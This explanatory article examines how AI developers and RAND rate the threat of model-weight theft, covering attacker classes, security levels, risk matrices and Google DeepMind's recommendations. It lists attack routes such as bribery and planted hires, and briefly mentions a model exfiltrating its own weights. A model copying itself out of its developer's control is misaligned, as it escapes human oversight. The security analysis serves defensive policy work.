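# How AI Developers Rate the Threat of Model-Weight Theft and Revise the Ratings

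## What it means to rate the threat of model-weight theft

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. The companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, keep these numbers secret. Since 2023, such companies have been publishing policies on how they guard their models and what might happen if that protection failed. The policies mostly rate the threat in words or ordered levels. A developer may call a risk "low", or claim that its security should stop one class of attacker but may not stop another. Such a rating is a judgement rather than a measured probability, and the developer may later revise it. To understand a revision, a reader has to know what the developer was rating, because "threat level" can mean at least three different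 things.

### What a thief gets

In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) describes a model as a set of numerical weights arranged in layers. The first layer processes the user's text, and each later layer processes the previous layer's output until the model produces an answer. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the output improves. Rescorla puts the cost of this initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a new purpose, costs comparatively little. Running a model is also comparatively inexpensive, though the most capable models still need specialised hardware.

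A study of how to secure weights by the US research organisation RAND (2024) shows how much more it costs to train a model than to run it. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, GPT-4's training cost would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. A thief who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND thinks that, besides the weights and computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, and it may be possible to infer that from the weights themselves. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), US senators compare such a theft to taking a finished product, whereas older industrial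 espionage took blueprints.

The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can monitor requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports, for example, that Anthropic disclosed that people had used its model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported the accounts. A developer can't do any of this with a copy running in someone else's data centre. The stolen copy will still refuse some requests if it was trained to, but the thief can train it to stop refusing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on models with public weights are "effectively meaningless", and a thief is in the same position as someone who downloads such a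 model.

Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, whose weights are public, are about six months to a year behind the leading models with secret weights, and closer on some tasks. If that gap holds, a thief would be months ahead of someone who downloads public weights, and that lead would shrink with every new public release.

### Neighbouring events

Weight theft here means unauthorised copying of the weights by people, whether they break in from outside or work for the developer. Four other kinds of event get similar headlines but need different ratings.

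When model weights leak to the public, the developer finds out along with everyone else. RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A state that steals weights for its own advantage has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the small number of known leaks is poor evidence of how often theft happens.

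In self-exfiltration, the model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. The same weights get out as when a person steals them, but the likelihood depends on how the model behaves and what its developer lets it access, so knowledge of human thieves is not enough to estimate it.

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, which transfers some of the ability without copying the weights. Developers routinely use it legitimately. According to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from three US agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), six Chinese firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The defences against distillation and weight theft differ enough that a company could do well at one and badly at the other. Against distillation,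 the agencies recommend looking for accounts that run without idle periods, verifying customers' identities, and varying the answers given to suspects or limiting the reasoning they can see, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). To protect weights, RAND recommends keeping all copies on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which staff and software reach the weights. In House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, a member asks whether distillation is the gravest threat. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute answers by pointing to the weights, which he thinks American companies could not protect from a determined Chinese effort.

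The mildest of the four is the theft of an API key, the password a customer's software uses to call the model over the internet. The thief uses the model at the customer's expense, but the developer's filters still apply and the developer can cancel the key.

### Three things that people call a threat level

When a developer says it has raised its protection against weight theft by one level, the level may stand for the class of attacker that its security can probably stop, such as a criminal gang but not a national intelligence service. RAND's widely cited scale of five attacker classes and five security levels works this way. Such a level describes the defences, so it would be the same whether the servers held a chess program or a model that could help design a pathogen.

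A rating of harm, by contrast, ignores the defences. It measures how bad the theft of the weights would be, which depends on what the model can do, who might take it and whether they could get something comparable elsewhere. RAND lists that last point among the considerations in choosing a security level. It also means that a harm rating can fall without any effort by the developer. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, the stolen copy is no longer worth much.

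Residual risk is the risk that remains after protections are taken into account. It depends on how likely someone is to attempt a theft, how likely the attempt is to succeed against current defences, and how much harm would follow. If a developer hardens its servers in the same month that it finishes a more dangerous model, it can stop a stronger class of attacker, but a theft would do more harm, so the residual risk may rise or fall. Readers told only that "the threat level has changed" can't tell whether the defences, the potential harm or the residual risk changed.

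Developers tend to publish the attacker class and a rough statement of harm, expressed as capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protection. Both usually appear in safety frameworks, which match a model's abilities and risks to a set of requirements. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Explicit ratings of residual risk are less common, though Anthropic has given one in words in its Risk Reports since February 2026.

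Developers often don't rate theft separately but treat it as one step in the rating of another danger, usually biological weapons. For example, a developer may rate the biological risk low because it filters requests and bans suspicious users, but that reasoning holds only if nobody steals the weights. When theft is one step among several, its likelihood can rise a great deal without changing the overall rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights and a 2% chance that the thief then uses them for a biological attack. The combined chance is 0.1%. If theft becomes four times as likely, at 20%, the combined chance rises to 0.4%, and most people would call both results "very low".

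### Likelihood, impact and the grid

The ordinary way to arrive at such words is in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for anyone who has to protect information systems. NIST issued the present edition in September 2012 to replace one from 2002. It treats risk as a function of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. For a deliberate attack the assessor first judges how likely an adversary is to begin, from the adversary's intent, capability and choice of targets. Next comes the likelihood that an attack, once begun, does harm in spite of the protections. The assessor combines these into an overall likelihood, rates the impact separately, and reads the level of risk off a grid. At every stage the answer is one of five words, and NIST attaches numbers to each:

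| Word | Score out of 100 | Score out of 10 | Will an adversary attack? | Harm expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0–4 | 0 | Highly unlikely | Negligible |
| Low | 5–20 | 2 | Unlikely | Limited |
| Moderate | 21–79 | 5 | Somewhat likely | Serious |
| High | 80–95 | 8 | Highly likely | Severe or catastrophic |
| Very high | 96–100 | 10 | Almost certain | Several severe or catastrophic effects |

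NIST states that these numbers are scores, which assessors assign from evidence, experience and judgement. They are not percentages, as its scale for accidents shows. On that scale, "very low" means less than once in ten years. An accident with a 5% chance of happening each year would occur about once in twenty years, so it is rated very low, although a score of 5 falls in the band for low. For attacks, the guide gives only the phrases in the table and no frequencies, so two assessors who agree that theft is "unlikely" may have quite different probabilities in mind.

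The grid that turns likelihood and impact into a level of risk looks like this:

| Impact | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Moderate likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| High | Low | Low | Moderate | High | High |
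| Very high | Low | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |

The bottom left-hand corner, where an event with the worst possible impact and a very low likelihood is rated a "low" risk, matters most for weight theft. A developer can therefore rate the residual risk of theft as low while believing, without contradiction, that a theft would be a catastrophe. The low rating then depends entirely on the estimate of likelihood, which relies on the claim that the protections work.

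NIST sets a standard for that claim. Its scale for the severity of a weakness allows a rating of "low" when a remedy is fully in place and somewhat effective. For "very low", the organisation must also have assessed the remedy and found it effective. Pickering notes in *Risk Matrices* that people commonly rate a risk again after adding a protection to show that the protection works. Unless somebody has tested the protection, this is circular, because the lower rating offered as evidence rests only on the assessor's confidence in the protection.

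### Why a rating needs a period

If the chance that someone steals a developer's weights is 5% in any one year, the chance of getting through five years without a theft is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the chance of at least one theft in that time is about 23%. The 5% and 23% figures describe the same danger, but someone who misread NIST's bands as percentages would call the first low and the second moderate.

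The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of theft stays the same and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption quite holds for weights, since attackers improve and old models lose their value, but a longer period still carries a higher chance of theft. Rating the risk over short periods can also make it look small. A developer that rates the risk every quarter, for the coming quarter only, could face a 1% chance of theft each time and correctly write "very low" twenty times in a row, even though the chance of a theft over those five years would be about 18%. NIST therefore wants each likelihood tied to a stated time frame, such as the next six months, the next year or the period up to some milestone. Without one, a reader cannot compare two ratings, even two from the same developer.

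### The trouble with matrices

Grids of this kind, called risk matrices, can also put risks in the wrong order. In a simple matrix with three bands on each side, probability runs from 0 to 1 and loss from 0 to 100, with boundaries at one third and two thirds of each scale. One risk has a probability of 0.30 and a loss of 60, so its expected loss (probability times loss) is 18. Another has a probability of 0.35 and a loss of 40, so its expected loss is 14. Both losses fall in the middle band, but a probability of 0.30 counts as low and 0.35 counts as medium. The larger risk therefore lands in the low–medium cell and the smaller one in the medium–medium cell, which any ordinary matrix ranks higher. A company that worked down its list from the top would deal with the smaller risk first.

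In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, the risk analyst Cox (2008) showed mathematically that this weakness is general. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than a tenth, and they can give the same rating to risks of very different size. If NIST's scores were real probabilities and losses, its broad middle band would rate both a probability of 0.21 with a loss of 21 and a probability of 0.79 with a loss of 79 as moderate, though the second expected loss is about fourteen times the first. Cox also found that when a hazard's frequent events are mild and its severe ones rare, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Weight theft may well be of this type, with many clumsy attempts that fail and, rarely, a state operation that succeeds. *Problems with Risk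 Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses the term "risk inversion" for rating the smaller of two risks higher, and illustrates it with a case from Cox about leaking fuel.

The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* points out an error in the NIST table that combines the likelihood that an attack begins with the likelihood that it does harm. A successful attack cannot be more likely than an attempted one, but the table sometimes rates it as more likely. For example, if the first likelihood is moderate and the second is very high, the table makes the overall likelihood high. Seven of the table's twenty-five cells contain this error. The institute has an interest in the matter because it promotes its own numerical method, but its arithmetic is correct. For weight theft, the error makes the rating more cautious because it overstates the likelihood.

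People who run risk workshops are the main defenders of risk matrices. Julian Talbot (2018) grants that matrices produce misleading ratings in inexperienced or biased hands, but finds that they get people arguing about the right things, bring some consistency to setting priorities and direct decision-makers to the largest risks. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. In a later reply, he objects that critics study the matrix in isolation, with poorly defined inputs, much as a laboratory might establish a drug's lethal dose without learning how people take it. This objection is reasonable for workshops, but weaker when a company publishes only its rating, because outsiders then miss the discussion that Talbot values more.

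A better argument for rating the threat in words is that nobody has the data for numbers. One or two known leaks cannot support a yearly rate of theft, and the most capable thieves do not report their successes. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, and waiting for conclusive data is also dangerous. A developer that published "3.7% a year" would be claiming a precision it does not have. When information about threats is vague and highly uncertain, as it usually is in a first assessment, NIST considers it appropriate to rate them in words, using only a few factors. It also warns that numbers lose much of their rigour when they rest on hidden subjective guesses. A developer could therefore often improve on a bare "low" by giving a range or defining the word, without giving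 an exact figure.

Both sides recommend nearly the same remedy. Cox recommends using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements embedded in them. NIST recommends annotating each value with the reasons for it, because otherwise experts drawing on their own experience may reach significantly different results. The reasons matter even more once a rating changes. On NIST's scale, a rise from 20 to 21 changes the label but a rise from 21 to 79 does not, so a reader would need the written reasons to know how much the risk had changed.

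## RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

Developers and evaluators take much of their vocabulary for discussing weight theft from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which six researchers from RAND and the security firm Pattern Labs published in 2024. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection from SL2 to SL4, according to the newsletter post *AI companies aren't planning to secure*. An example *Safety & Security Framework* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sets the goals of SL3 as a minimum.

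RAND (2024) noted that the safety frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI had published by the end of 2023 did not yet include concrete security plans. General guides such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework were little help, because they had moved away from fixed levels and left each organisation to set its own requirements. That is reasonable for a company whose breaches hurt mainly itself, but when a breach could hurt many other people, outsiders need to know what the company means by "robust", a word that two security teams may use very differently. RAND therefore fixed the levels in advance and tied each one to a kind of attacker.

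### Five attackers, five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation and any infrastructure or access the operation starts with. A system reaches a security level when it can probably stop operations of the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | Starts with | Level that should stop it |
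|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has far fewer resources | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has access to sensitive systems | SL3 |
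| OC4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access that took decades to develop | SL5 |

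The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so moving from SL4 to SL5 is a much bigger job than a difference of one level implies. The budgets also understate what states can do, since they cover only the operation itself. A state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them at little extra cost.

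Each class describes an operation, so the same organisation can appear in several. A skilled hacking group counts as OC2 when it attacks targets at random. RAND thinks the top cyber nations can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer that admits it "could not stop a state" therefore leaves unclear whether it means the state's routine operations, most of which SL4 would stop, or its top priorities, most of which SL5 would stop.

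RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND counts them among the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL2 and SL4 systems should stop "most" operations of their class, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. A system can therefore meet the definition of its level and still be breached by an attacker of the matching class.

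RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each benchmark includes everything from the levels below. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication and a log of access to sensitive files. At SL2 the weights stay on servers and off staff laptops, and outside reviewers examine the security. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that resists copying, and adds a programme against insider threats. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware, including limits on how fast data can leave. These limits slow theft because frontier models take up terabytes, and sending out one terabyte at one megabyte a second takes more than eleven days. At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where customers are using the model, and nobody works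 near them unsupervised.

### Thirty-eight ways in

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways a thief could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are common computer crimes, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include extortion, an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND also includes distillation, although it is not weight theft.

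The candidate attack vectors came mostly from published literature and from experts. RAND kept a vector if it found evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real but unpublicized cases.

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Six worked on government information security in national security posts, and six were prominent in the security industry. There were also four independent AI experts with experience at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats. Nearly half the panel worked for companies whose security the scale would grade. They could tell RAND things about those companies that nobody else could, but they also had an interest in where the levels were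 set.

The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND then showed them tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops where they could argue in person. RAND encouraged the experts to start with the scores they thought wrong, and most commented on a minority of the vectors. Since some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, the published scores are RAND's judgement of the central opinion, not true averages. RAND disregarded any claim that the evidence directly contradicted, for example that a class of attacker could not use a vector that its members had already used several times.

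Each score stands for a band of probability:

| Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

Three rows from RAND's table show how the scores vary with the attacker:

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing staff or gaining their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising services or equipment the developer uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
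| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

By these figures, an amateur who tries bribery has at most a 20% chance of success, a crime syndicate has a 60–80% chance, and a state's top-priority operation has more than an 80% chance. Going through a supplier is a little easier, with a 20–40% chance for a lone professional and more than 80% for a routine state operation. Planting a job candidate gives a routine state operation roughly an even chance and non-state attackers at most a 20% chance.

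These figures rate how likely an attack is to succeed, where "success" means that it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. They are therefore not the chance of stealing the weights. They assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection, so they are a poor guide to the risk for a developer with stronger protection. They also take into account whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. Each score describes the most capable member of the class for that vector. This matters most in OC3, where the best briber and the best hacker may be quite different people.

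RAND treats any score above 1 as feasible. By that standard, its table has 10 feasible attack vectors for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. The largest increase is from OC2 to OC3, the first class for which bribery, extortion and direct physical access are feasible. Nine vectors in the table are feasible only for states, though RAND gives the number as eight in one part of its text and about a dozen in another.

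### From single scores to one level

RAND first placed each security measure in the lowest level at which the matching attacker scores above 1 on the attack vector the measure is meant to block. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Defences against planted job candidates start at SL4. A military takeover scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for every other attacker class, so it becomes a concern only at SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with experts, because some measures affect one another and some serve only as backups in case others fail.

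The cut-off leaves some risk at every level. A vector with a score of 1 can still work up to a fifth of the time, and RAND points out that the chance of somebody succeeding grows with the number of attempts and the number of years.

A developer's overall security level also has to be the level of its weakest route, because thieves choose which route to take. Suppose a developer has reduced the chance of a successful theft to 1% on 37 of the 38 vectors, but someone has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief would have a 60% chance. The average across all 38 vectors is about 2.6%, but a thief who knows about the spare copy still has a 60% chance. RAND gives spare copies as an example of such a gap, and warns that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The weakest route matters most against the strongest attackers,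 because an amateur may never find the spare copy, while an operation with a thousand people and several years probably will.

The same reasoning applies to the settings in which a developer keeps a model. RAND considers five: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. If customers use a well-guarded copy while researchers use a loosely guarded one, a thief will go after the researchers' copy.

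Within a single route, however, adding layers of defence can help the defender, because a thief must get through all of them. If the layers are independent, the thief's chance of success is the product of the chances against each layer. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. With an even chance against each layer (another invented figure), an attacker would get through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator holds the keys to all eight, a thief could get through them all by bribing that person.

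### The limits RAND admits

One or two known leaks are too few to check the scores against. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never learned of the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about, and most intrusions by the best attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. A count of detected attacks would make the advanced vectors look rarer and harder than they are. That is a good reason to ask experts instead, and RAND suspects its assessments may, if anything, understate the threat. But no data can settle a disagreement over whether bribery by a crime syndicate deserves a 3 or a 4.

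The experts agreed least about the strongest attackers. They largely agreed on the feasibility of attacks by OC1 to OC3 and on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark would already stop every attacker, and others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about basic measures such as limiting access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A claim to have reached SL4 therefore has a much less settled meaning than a claim to have reached SL2, which is fairly well understood, although SL4 and SL5 are the levels that matter if states are the most likely thieves.

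Putting the listed controls in place does not guarantee a level either. RAND presents its benchmarks as a starting point, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. SL3 is defined by an outcome, that the system can probably stop a crime syndicate or an insider, whereas its benchmark is a list of measures. A developer could have every measure on the list and still lose its weights to a syndicate because it configured one of them badly, or it could stop the same syndicate with different measures. A company that claims "SL3" may mean the outcome or the list, and outsiders can check the list much more easily.

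The scores also reflect conditions in 2024. RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI. Routine state operations scored only 2 on one of those five, distillation. Two years later, American agencies were accusing six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale, which suggests that 2 was too low, at least for copying part of a model's ability. The scores assume a foreign state that acts in secret, so a developer whose own government is willing to act against it at home would have a harder time protecting its weights.

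Better AI could also make a security level less protective even if the defences stay the same. Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will give less-resourced attackers growing power. If a lone professional with $10,000 can one day do what now takes ten people and $1 million, a system that meets SL2 today will no longer stop OC2 attackers.

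### Work on the highest levels since 2024

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible to achieve. It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and it warned that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. Much of the later work is intended to shorten that time.

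In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, Thiergart described a task force of about 40 people that wants American developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. She co-leads it with the head of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, by the institute, reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, and says they are drafting a technical roadmap and a standard. Nevo proposes a national sprint towards SL5.

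Thiergart thinks that SL5, unlike the levels below it, will need industry and government to work together, but she doubts that the government's usual methods would suit AI companies. Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, security clearances take too long, and strict separation of information would slow research too much. She says the engineers would also refuse to move to data centres in the desert. She wants defenders to treat the AI models themselves as possible insiders, which RAND's five classes of human attacker do not cover. She leaves open whether a developer could run a model for users at SL5.

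RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) argues that a developer could build an SL5 data centre today with proven technology, provided it did nothing except run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proof to check the design of the most critical components. Because the centre would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, the paper recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. The design addresses a narrower problem than the one RAND called unsolvable in 2024, since it gives up much of the connectivity that made defence so hard and leaves out training and research. It is still a proposal, and the paper recommends detailed engineering and prototypes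 as the next step.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also extends the scale, applying it to the techniques and know-how behind a model, which a thief may be able to carry away in a conversation. It keeps the five attacker classes, lists 44 attack vectors, and draws on 20 experts. To avoid confusion, it renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, and calls the new ones ISL1 to ISL5, for insights. A developer that thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2 at the same time. A company that says it is "working towards SL4" now needs to specify whether it means the level for weights or for insights.

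NIST, a US government agency, released a first draft of guidance on AI data centre security in 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The draft analyses threats and gaps in the infrastructure that trains and runs models, and proposes basic solutions.

### Where developers stand

Published estimates place the leading developers around SL2 or SL3. In 2024, RAND found that frontier companies had not yet fully implemented several measures from the SL3 benchmark, including insider-threat programmes, so by RAND's account they had not reached SL3 as a group.

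Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She called this her own estimate, since no company had published its position. Two months later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated flatly that no company met SL3. The two are compatible, because a company still moving towards SL3 has not met it.

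*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter, gives frontier companies a more favourable rating of broadly SL3, meaning they can disrupt syndicates and insiders but not states. If both this and the 2025 estimates are right, the companies gained about a level in a year. But different people made the estimates, and being "broadly equivalent" to a level is a looser test than meeting it. The newsletter also reports evidence against its estimate. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, on the day the company began a limited release. Using a model is worth much less to an attacker than having its weights, but under the SL3 benchmark a developer's suppliers should be about as secure as the developer.

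## How Google DeepMind rates the harm if weights were stolen

RAND's levels measure how strong a developer's defences are, but they don't specify which models need which level. Google DeepMind addresses that question in its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out its policy on severe risks from AI. The company published the first version in May 2024, and its *Frontier safety* page lists three revisions since, the latest from April 2026.

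For each field of risk, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets a "Critical Capability Level", its name for a capability threshold, at the least ability a model would need to do so. For each threshold, it considers how bad it would be if someone stole the weights of a model that reached it, since whoever holds the weights may be able to strip out the safeguards, and recommends a RAND security level. The latest text, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), addresses this recommendation to every frontier developer, as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI should apply".

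Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to a critical threshold. It sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical one, which is meant to give it time to react before the next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, the company analyses the risk more closely and draws up a response plan.

| What the model can do | Feb 2025 | Sept 2025 | April 2026 |
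|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with few resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Make cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations drastically cheaper | SL2 | Dropped | – |
| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings | – | SL2 | SL2+ |
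| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

On RAND's scale, SL2 should stop a lone professional attacker, SL3 a crime syndicate or an insider, and SL4 most routine state operations. Google DeepMind added SL2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-funded attackers who don't work for a state.

### Why a biological model gets a low level

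Google DeepMind argues that defences against some CBRN weapons are hard to build, so the theft or leak of a model that helps people make these weapons could be highly damaging. This alone would support strong security. But the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources, and Google DeepMind thinks they are unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at the level of OC3, RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders.

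The second step works only if the thief and the user are the same person. A syndicate could steal the weights and sell them, or put them online after a failed extortion. Suppose, with invented figures, that syndicates and insiders together have a 10% chance of stealing the weights in a given year, and that a successful thief sells or leaks them one time in five. The weights then have a 2% chance each year of reaching people who could not have stolen them. Google DeepMind mentions leaks when it describes the danger, but its reason for lowering the level applies only to people who would have to steal the weights themselves.

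Insiders are also a difficulty, because an employee who can access the weights and wants to cause mass casualties would be both a poorly resourced actor and an OC3 threat.

The argument still has some merit. A state that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, and someone who buys a stolen copy still needs specialised hardware and the skill to run it. Both make a theft less likely to lead to an attack. How much less likely depends on how often stolen weights would be sold or passed on, which Google DeepMind does not estimate.

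### Cyberattacks and the cost of security

Google DeepMind reasons differently about cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists attackers, yet it recommends a security level that would not stop them. It expects the harm to be limited because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt. It concludes that higher levels, "and the resulting costs to innovation, are likely not warranted". Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) made the same point more openly, calling the net harm from a theft "relatively ambiguous".

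Whether defenders can keep up depends partly on when the model is stolen. A thief can start using it immediately, whereas defenders have to find the weaknesses in their systems, write fixes and get them installed. The theft may add little harm if defenders have already had the model for six months, but a thief who steals it during testing, before any defender outside the company has used it, has a head start.

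Google DeepMind's argument that security would hold back innovation is harder to assess, because the company does not say how or by how much. The effect is probably real. Thiergart, for example, complains that strict separation of information would slow research too much, and slower research also delays useful products, including tools for defence. But the developer bears much of the burden of security, while much of the harm from a cyberattack falls on other people. This gives the company an incentive to find the balance "ambiguous", so outsiders have reason to ask for its estimates.

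The case for SL2 on harmful manipulation, a threshold added in September 2025, also relies on society's ability to respond. Google DeepMind expects this harm to develop more slowly and thinks social defences against large-scale misuse are viable. It calls the threshold exploratory and says its assessment may change substantially.

### Models that do AI research

The highest levels apply to models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explains that the uncontrolled spread of such models could make it much harder for society to manage the pace of AI development. A thief could use a stolen model to build a stronger one with dangerous abilities that the original lacked.

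Google DeepMind recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates progress. Since September 2025 it has also given a reason for going no higher. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would be worth less to a thief. This is plausible, since someone who took only the weights would lack Google's software, data and computing power, but thieves can also take software and know-how.

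Google DeepMind's reasoning about biological weapons also implies that this threshold should have a higher level than SL3. In its CBRN recommendation, Google DeepMind set the level by considering who would gain most from the model and whether they could steal it. A model that accelerates AI research would mainly benefit those with enough computing power to train new models, chiefly states and large companies, and SL3 does not reliably stop states.

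Google DeepMind does recommend SL4 for the next threshold, a model that can replace any team of Google researchers working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. It thinks a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to quickly reach abilities far beyond those in its other thresholds, which would be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence. Here it accepts "substantial innovation costs". It doesn't explain why it stops at SL4. By RAND's definition, a state that made the theft a top priority could still steal from an SL4 system, and a model that automates AI research is an obvious target for such an effort. Google DeepMind most likely stops at SL4 because SL5 is impractical, since RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build it.

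### How the recommendations changed

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, described five of the company's own security levels, numbered 0 to 4, but left matching them to thresholds for later. Level 0 was ordinary industry practice. Level 1 limited access to the most valuable models and corresponded roughly to level 3 in an earlier RAND working paper. Level 4 generally prevented people from reaching the weights at all and corresponded roughly to RAND's level 5.

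In February 2025, version 2.0 replaced this scheme with RAND's levels and recommended SL2 to SL4. This did not lower any recommendation, since the first version had made none. But in the 2024 scheme, the first step above ordinary practice was roughly RAND's level 3 and the scale went up to level 5, so a reader of the first version might have expected higher recommendations.

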